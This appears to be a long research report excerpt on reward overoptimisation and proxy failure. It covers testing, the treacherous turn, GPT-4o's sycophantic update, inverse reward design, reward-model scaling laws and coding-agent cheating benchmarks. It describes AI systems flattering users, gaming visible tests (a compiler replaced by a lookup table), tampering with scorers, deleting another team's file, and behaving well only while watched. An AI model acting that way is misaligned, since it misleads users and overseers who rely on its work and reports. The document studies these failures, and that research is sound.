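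An obvious answer is to test the system before relying on it. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher presents this as an objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Engineers would keep the system in a simulated environment and test it repeatedly. If it behaved well every time, they could reasonably infer that it was safe and release it.

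Arbital replies with a comparison to drawing balls from barrels. Independent random draws from barrel A support a statistical guarantee about later draws from A but not about draws from barrel B, although they may still be useful evidence about B if the two barrels are alike. Here, barrel A is a system choosing from few options, and barrel B is the same system choosing from many. The argument needs a specific reason to think the barrels differ, and the wider choice of policies is one. It doesn't rely on a general distrust of induction, since nobody doubts that electrons will have the same mass next year.

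This is a good reply to anyone who would test a system under one set of conditions and use it under another. It is weaker against Danaher's version, in which engineers would test the system in an environment that recreates real situations, and so would draw from barrel B. Whether they can make those draws in time is still disputed.

The company with the help desk can mostly test for this failure in advance. It could have the agent draft replies to a few dozen technical tickets, 16 drafts each, and have an expert read the highest-scoring draft for each ticket without sending it. About 97% would be discouraging replies, so the expert would notice within minutes. The company could do the same on billing questions with 5,000 drafts, or inspect a version trained for ten times as long before releasing it. These tests can't cover options that the system does not yet have.

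A system that can recognise a test raises a harder problem, because it might behave well only to pass. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Arbital quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a stranger promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday. The transaction would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether the offer is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

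Danaher worries that if good behaviour never counts for much, perhaps no amount of testing could show that a system was safe. He compares Bostrom's position to sceptical theism, the view that people cannot infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it looks pointless. Yudkowsky accepts that watching outward behaviour over a short period cannot provide strong evidence about a strategic system. He recommends looking for other kinds of evidence, such as a record of the system's reasoning from before it could have learned to hide anything. The con man example shows that the doubt has limits, since people can be wary of business partners without doubting everything. The support agent can fail without behaving strategically, because it sends the draft with the highest score, and its tests would show that it does this.

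### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing under the right conditions can still fail if the test measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

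OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory use and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

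Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the scores generally looked fine. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

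The A/B test sampled the right population, since its participants were real ChatGPT users. A larger test would probably have been just as encouraging, because it would also have measured whether people liked the replies, and training had just begun to reward something very similar. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a flattering reply that day, but not whether the reply left them worse off a month later, as it can.

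In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert uses the episode to distinguish overoptimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so its score drops on fresh examples of the same task. A model that overoptimises gets better at the proxy, and its proxy score holds up on fresh examples too. Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. If the help desk set some tickets aside and checked whether they stayed closed, it would only confirm that the agent had learned to close tickets. But the contrast is too sharp when the proxy is a reward model because, as Lambert also notes, a reward model can overfit the comparisons it was trained on.

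The episode is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Lambert goes further, saying that the user-feedback signal overpowered the others, and offers the intuition that reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to raise. The episode also does not cleanly show the effect of stronger optimisation against a fixed proxy, because OpenAI changed the reward itself.

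After the episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. A comparable check for the help desk would be to phone some of the customers whose tickets stayed closed and ask whether their problem was solved.

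## Change the environment and keep the optimiser fixed

The manager who wants to extend the help desk to technical faults would change only the tickets and keep the same reward model and number of drafts. A fair test of this plan measures true performance under the new conditions while holding the search effort constant, whether that means drafts per ticket, length of training or a planner's computing time. If the company also doubled the number of drafts, it couldn't tell which change had caused a drop in performance.

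The company should also have experts score some randomly chosen drafts. If the drafts with the highest proxy scores are worse than the random ones, the proxy is ranking drafts badly, which an ordinary loss of skill wouldn't explain.

### How an environment can change

Sometimes the system meets a situation that the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer whose robot, built to cross grass and dirt, comes to lava. The engineer never decided what lava should score, but the reward function still returns a number for it. A reward model likewise scores outputs with a type of fault that no annotator ever saw.

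In other cases every situation is familiar and only the proportions change. The support agent failed this way on technical faults, since each plan kept its proxy and true values. This can also happen to a real reward model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained one that picked the better of two replies 93.6% of the time on ordinary chat and 70.6% of the time on a harder set. With its scores unchanged, the model would be right about 91% of the time if nine in ten of a company's conversations were ordinary, and about 73% of the time if nine in ten were hard.

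A new environment can also break the correlation between a signal and what it stood for. In the mathematics section of RewardBench, a standard set of paired replies for testing reward models, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well partly by favouring boxed answers. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to zero, so the box was one of several cues.

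A company needs different evidence for each of these changes. If only the proportions of familiar situations will change, it can reweight the expert scores it already has. If new situations will appear, it needs new expert scores for them. To find out whether the signal still tracks the outcome, it has to compare the two again, for instance by checking whether closed tickets still mean solved problems after an update that closes idle tickets automatically.

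### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually check a reward by looking at the behaviour it produces in a training environment, so it may not reflect what they want in situations they overlooked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that an agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in that environment, instead of as a definition of the goal everywhere. They call the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one *inverse reward design*.

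The agent begins by working out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the proxy. It describes this behaviour by its average features, such as the number of grass cells crossed, which form a list φ. A candidate for the true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, so w·φ is the true reward that the behaviour would earn if w were correct. The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

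P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ).

The number β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w, given the designer's proxy.

In an invented example, the training map offers two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass. The proxy gives a penalty of 1 per dirt cell and 3 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route, for a total penalty of 6 instead of 12. For simplicity, let β be 1 and suppose the designer's only alternative was a proxy that would have sent the robot over the grass. If the true penalty for grass is 3, the probability that the designer chooses this proxy over the alternative is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%. If the true penalty for grass is only 1, the grass route is better and the probability is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 11.9%. The designer is therefore about eight times as likely to choose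 this proxy when the true penalty for grass is 3 as when it is 1.

The proxy provides no such evidence about lava. Neither training route crosses any, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero. The written proxy is equally probable whether the true reward for a lava cell is −20, 0 or +20, so the agent keeps the probabilities it started with, which we will assume are a third each.

The robot now gets a new map. The short route crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses eight cells of dirt.

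| True value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −42 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +20 | 38 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a reward of zero and drives through it. A robot that is uncertain about the true reward but plans for the average does the same, because planning for the average is equivalent to planning with a single reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent pick the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava. The detour scores 6 points less than driving through if lava is harmless, and 46 less if lava is valuable. They concede that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and suggest having it ask the designer instead.

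The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. One approximation samples some alternative proxies, and another treats the robot's training behaviour as if it were β demonstrations by an expert. The worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks worst. In a preliminary comparison, the average features of the training behaviour worked best as the reference point.

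### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy reward as written with robots that used each approximation, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain. One version only added lava to the test map. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. A robot that took its proxy literally could head for lava because the sensor its proxy relied on indicated a target there. The cautious robot treated a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely, so it went to the target that both sensors indicated.

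The two harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the proxy was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as one of those three terrains.

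The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one. Results with the linear formula were much like those of the simpler versions. The classifier made the task harder for every method, because a map with many lava cells is fairly likely to have at least one that the classifier labels as the target. The paper plots the rates but doesn't state them in the text.

The experiment isolates the effect of the environment well, because the literal robot plans in the same way on both maps. It is weaker support for inverse reward design, because no person wrote the proxies, and in the simpler versions they were drawn at random. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one. "Inverse Reward Design" notes that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would be close enough.

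Mechergui and Sreedharan raise a more basic objection to inverse reward design, which looks for a single reward that suits both the environment the designer had in mind and the real one. Their example of the confused switches suggests that there may be no such reward. They propose that the agent instead infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, since those expectations carry over to the real environment. The objection is weak for Lavaland, where the designer just didn't think of lava.

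### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Language-model researchers usually run a simpler test without an optimiser. They take pairs of replies where the better one is known, change the prompts or the replies, and count how often a fixed reward model still scores the better reply higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on either general chat or mathematics, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their averages for the usual kind of reward model, which adds a scoring layer to a language model. It also gives results for the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained and tested on altered versions of RewardBench, with changes ranging from typos to renamed variables in code.

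| Study | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, trained on chat | Replies paraphrased or translated | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| Razin and colleagues, trained on chat | Mathematics and code | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Razin and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Chat and code | 97.1% | 50.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Altered chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Altered reasoning problems | 86.6% | 65.9% |

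The models trained on mathematics did no better than guessing on chat and code, despite scoring 97.1% on mathematics. But the same models scored 98.8% on a different collection of mathematics problems, so an unfamiliar test set isn't always harder. Some of the drops Wu and colleagues report also come from deliberate traps, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program. Paraphrasing alone lowered their model's chat score by 5 points, so the larger drops don't predict what a company would see with ordinary customers.

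Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank its training replies perfectly and still fail on paraphrases of them. They wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained two kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. The usual kind computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to capture meaning. The other kind, an *implicit* reward model, computes its score from how much more probable training has made the reply's exact words. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the usual kind still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit kind ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

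When both kinds of reward model were trained on chat, the implicit models did better than the usual kind on mathematics and code, at 72.0% against 62.1%. The usual kind is therefore not always safer, and a company still has to test a reward model whichever type it chooses.

The choice of training comparisons also matters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports the results of training on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets separately, with the same language model and test set each time. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the kinds of replies in the test set.

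Translation is another controlled change, because the content stays the same. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages. Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for language models prompted to act as judges, and by more than 8% for trained reward models. Later models do better. *CroCo* (2026) reports two that beat the earlier results. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges on images with text, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh.

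Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that evaluators can rank replies correctly within each language but still give equivalent replies higher scores in some languages than in others, a problem that stable accuracy can hide. One reward model ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad reply scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores.

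A help desk might never notice this bias if the drafts it ranks for each ticket are all in the customer's language. But if the drafts for one ticket were in different languages, a poor draft in a favoured language could beat a good one in English. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy in training might learn to collect reward by switching languages.

Some of the measured differences may come from the translations. Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues, who built the dataset, say they used Google Translate and had people check the output. They also found that reward models perform better on better translations.

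All these studies test the proxy on its own. Few controlled experiments on language models seem to apply the same amount of optimisation in the old and new environments and then measure true performance. Lavaland does this, but on a small grid with artificial rewards.

### Whether the environment creates the gap

Whether a new environment creates a gap or only reveals one depends on which situations count.

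If the gap covers all possible situations, as it has so far in this report, the Lavaland proxy was wrong about lava from the moment the designer wrote it. The new map reveals the gap but doesn't widen it, so the natural remedy is to correct the proxy.

If the gap between the proxy and the true objective covers only training situations, which contained no lava, then adding lava to the set of situations creates a disagreement that did not exist before. Under this definition, the designer can fairly claim that the proxy was right for the job it was built for, and keeping the robot away from lava is a reasonable remedy.

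A proxy with the right penalty for lava would have made the robot avoid it on the same map, so on either use, the environment alone didn't cause the harm.

Reported accuracy figures usually apply only to a particular set of situations. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a particular distribution of replies, and warns that a benchmark figure can mislead if training uses different prompts and replies. Some theoretical guarantees have the same limit. The lower bound on true reward in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does. A company can't use a result about training situations to claim that the proxy is sound in general.

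The wider use has its own problem, because it assumes that the true objective already has an answer for every situation, and sometimes nobody has decided on one. If the help desk began serving customers who want a fault explained but not fixed, the company might have to decide for the first time what counts as a solved problem. Until it did, there would be no right answer to compare the proxy with, so it would be odd to say that the error had been there all along.

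### Passing in every environment with a weak optimiser

Testing in many environments can still fail to reveal an error if the optimiser rarely finds it. Suppose the company keeps the agent at four drafts per ticket and tries it on ten new groups of customers. In each group, one draft in a thousand is discouraging, the same rate as on billing questions. An expert reads the winning drafts for 20 tickets from each group. The 200 tickets involve 800 drafts, so the chance that none is discouraging is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%.

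The agent could easily pass with all ten groups, but with a thousand drafts per ticket it would discourage most of the same customers, as on billing questions.

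## Strengthen the optimiser and keep the environment fixed

The other manager would keep the billing questions and the customers but train for longer on the same reward. To test this plan, the company keeps the tickets and the proxy fixed and increases the search effort in steps. At each step, it takes the replies the agent would send and plots their average proxy score and average expert score against search effort. The proxy average should rise whatever happens to the customers, so the company looks for the step at which the expert average stops rising with it.

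Each step should multiply the number of drafts, for example 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, because 510 drafts give almost the same result as 500. For reinforcement learning, the company would save a copy of the policy at intervals during training and have experts score replies from each copy. The experts shouldn't know which step a reply came from, since they might mark down the heavily optimised ones out of suspicion.

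Stronger optimisation also makes rare errors easier to find in a small sample. In the invented example, an expert could easily read the winning replies to 200 tickets, each chosen from four drafts, without seeing a discouraging one. With a thousand drafts per ticket, about 13 of the winning replies to 20 tickets should be discouraging.

### Nine faulty proxies

Pan and colleagues, who distinguished the three sources of mismatch, ran an early controlled study of this kind. They wrote the true rewards and the faulty proxies themselves, so they could measure both exactly. They used four environments. One simulated traffic, with a few software-driven cars among human-like drivers. Another simulated an epidemic in which the agent tightened or loosened social distancing rules. The third simulated a diabetic patient who needed insulin, and the fourth was the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane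 flies along a river shooting at enemies.

They measured the optimiser's strength mainly by the size of the agent's neural network. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and trained each network on the same proxy.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
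| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health given too little weight | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
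| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Some faults were harmless because they happened to encourage useful behaviour. The Riverraid agent with the shooting penalty earned its proxy reward by staying alive and firing as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected ordinary game points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game ran on.

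The five falls varied in seriousness. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true objective was the patient's total cost, which counted $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. For the larger networks to cost more overall, they must have used over 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit they prevented. Many patients would still choose the safer treatment if they could afford it, so this case counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues chose an objective to suit a patient who couldn't.

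Pan and colleagues also tried three other measures of strength, each in a single environment:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- **Action precision.** In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer values. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
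- **Observation quality.** In the epidemic, more testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. Proxy reward stayed similar and true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid proxy did harm as training went on, although Pan and colleagues list what appears to be the same proxy among the four that did no harm as networks grew. This matters for the manager's plan because a proxy that passes a test with larger networks may still do harm under longer training. In the other two cases, the proxy reward barely changed while the true reward fell, so a company can't treat a flat proxy score as a sign that nothing has changed.

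### The car that stops merging

The clearest abrupt fall was in the slip-road case, where the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls a car on the slip road. Several times a second, the agent receives the position and speed of its own car and of the cars just ahead and behind, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.

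With a small network, the agent speeds up and pulls into a gap. The cars behind briefly slow down to make room, which slightly lowers average speed. With a larger network, the agent brakes on the slip road and stays there. Average speed rises because the motorway traffic never has to make room, but average commuting time also rises.

Braking is simple enough that a small network could in principle do it, but training found this policy only with larger networks, and the experiment doesn't show why. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. Below the critical size, the agent merges, and the designer sees no trend that would predict the braking. The help desk could miss a similar change between two of its test steps, so it should test the exact amount of optimisation it plans to use, and somewhat more, instead of extrapolating from weaker settings.

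Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were bad from the start by calculating the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training, and again for the policy that reached the highest proxy reward. In most of the cases where true reward fell, the correlation was clearly positive. It was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but still high. The merging case was the exception, with a negative correlation. A designer who measured the correlation would have been warned in that case, but not for most of the other proxies that failed.

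### The gold-reward experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* extended Pan and colleagues' work on simulated agents to language models and fitted formulas to the results. The gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled the higher-scoring reply in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

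The proxy was small, with 12 million parameters. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

| Drafts | Winning answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

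Ten drafts were enough for the proxy to select the right answer, but from a hundred it selected nonsense. The gold score recovers at 30,000 drafts because individual prompts don't follow the average curve closely. In the last row, the gold model scored a pothole above a sponge, which shows a weakness of the method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, not any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

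### Where true reward peaks

To describe the curves, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. Let R be the average gold score, with zero as the reference policy's average and one standard deviation of the gold score as the unit. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

R(d) = d(a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

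where log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, a is the rate at which true reward rises at the start, and b determines how quickly that gain wears off.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b exp(a/b − 1).

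Suppose a is 1 for both methods, and b is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 7.4 nats |
| True reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain is gone | 16 nats | 54.6 nats |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of drafts. Four nats correspond to about 147 drafts, and 16 nats to about 24 million. In this example, true reward would still be 0.95 with a thousand drafts and 0.66 with 60,000. It is within about 2% of its peak anywhere between 50 and 500 drafts, so a company using best-of-n needs to locate the peak only roughly.

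The peak is more sensitive to estimation errors in reinforcement learning, because its position depends exponentially on the ratio of a to b. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and its height would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. A small error in estimating b from early training could therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, about 6 nats, before they ran up to 60,000 drafts, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the gold scores well in the larger runs too. They picked the formula for reinforcement learning from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

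### Why the curves turn down

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to produce a peak in the true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average on the proxy then has a true reward that is, on average, one point above average. The other point is noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score. For it to fall, the noise must be of a different kind, or the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the replies the proxy was trained on.

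Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the downturn. A reward model may learn to favour length from comparisons in which longer answers were better, then keep rewarding it after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments, but they did not test this explanation separately in the gold-reward experiment, so it remains an interpretation of b.

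### What moved the peak

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model and change only b, which shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Under the formula, a smaller b makes the peak higher and moves it further out. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size.

Reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. The additional comparisons had to be new. Training four times on the same 2,000 left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially.

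The size of the policy mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a weak trend.

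### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Since 2023 many developers have done without a separate reward model. In *direct preference optimisation* and similar methods, they train the policy directly on the annotators' choices, making the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured relative to the reference policy's. There is still a proxy, because the policy contains an implicit reward model of the kind that Razin and colleagues tested on paraphrases.

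Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same hump in these methods. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using three versions of the method, three model sizes and seven settings for how far the policy could move from the reference policy. Instead of the gold score, they used GPT-4's comparisons of each summary with the one in the dataset.

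Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further away. With the loosest settings, the models were often at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quality rises and then falls, but it gives little reason to prefer one formula over the other.

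Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure with a small example. Suppose annotators compare replies A and B twice, preferring each once, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The training objective depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that gives each 50% is optimal, but so is one that gives each 1% and the remaining 98% to C, a reply no annotator saw. Real preference data covers a tiny share of possible replies, so almost any reply could take the place of C. In a small artificial environment, the methods moved probability onto sequences missing from the data.

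The usual training statistics were little help in predicting the failure. For two of the three methods, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of replies had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. The third method showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it and hardly overoptimised at all under one method. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered but that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation. The results are compatible because, when the policy contains its own implicit reward model, enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model.

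### Evidence that stronger models exploit less

Two sets of results from 2026 seem to contradict the idea that stronger systems exploit their proxies more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test used both in one query. *SpecBench* measured the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

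Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, though it never reached zero. The gap could be larger on longer programs. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on tasks with over 25,000.

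The second set comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often an agent cheats while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The tracker gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal also reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

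Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. It also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are good reasons to trust the comparison between models, at least for these 25 scenarios.

Other scenarios give very different numbers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built CheatBench, a benchmark in which agents face hard tasks and can find a shortcut such as a file with the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next best model 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. Reading an answer file that nobody has told the agent to avoid is also less clearly cheating than deleting a colleague's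 work. A rate of 0.8% on one benchmark therefore can't be treated as a general property of the model.

### Stronger models and stronger optimisation

These results and the overoptimisation curves measure different things. Gao and colleagues increased the optimisation of one policy against one flawed reward. Gray Swan compared finished products from several companies, which differ in their data, their rewards and any training their developers added to discourage cheating. None of the models was being trained against Gray Swan's scorer. A low rate is a good sign about the finished agent, and may well show that its developer repaired some faulty rewards, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained that agent for months on a new faulty reward.

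In *SpecBench*, more capable models tended to have a smaller difference between their results on visible and hidden tests. But when Zhao and colleagues let the same agents keep searching for programs that passed more visible tests, the difference did not reliably shrink, and in several settings it grew.

In one search, for example, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. At one point it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept whichever program had the highest visible score, so it kept the table.

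That was overoptimisation in the strict sense, since the proxy score rose and the true score fell. The difference between the two scores can also grow when both improve. If an agent went from passing 60% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden tests to passing 90% and 70%, the difference would double, but the user would get a better program.

A large difference isn't always caused by cheating either. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that agents more often built features that worked alone but not together. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The agent could make the database features work together, but the original visible tests hadn't required it. It seems to have lacked the ability to do the same for the compiler. *EvilGenie*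 (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to an AI judge's ability to detect cheating on programming problems. Part of stronger models' advantage on *SpecBench* is probably due to better programming.

There is evidence against relying on capability alone. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code although they could say, when asked, that users wouldn't want this. Zhao and colleagues also cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which reports that the exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning. This result is more relevant to the manager's plan than any ranking of finished models.

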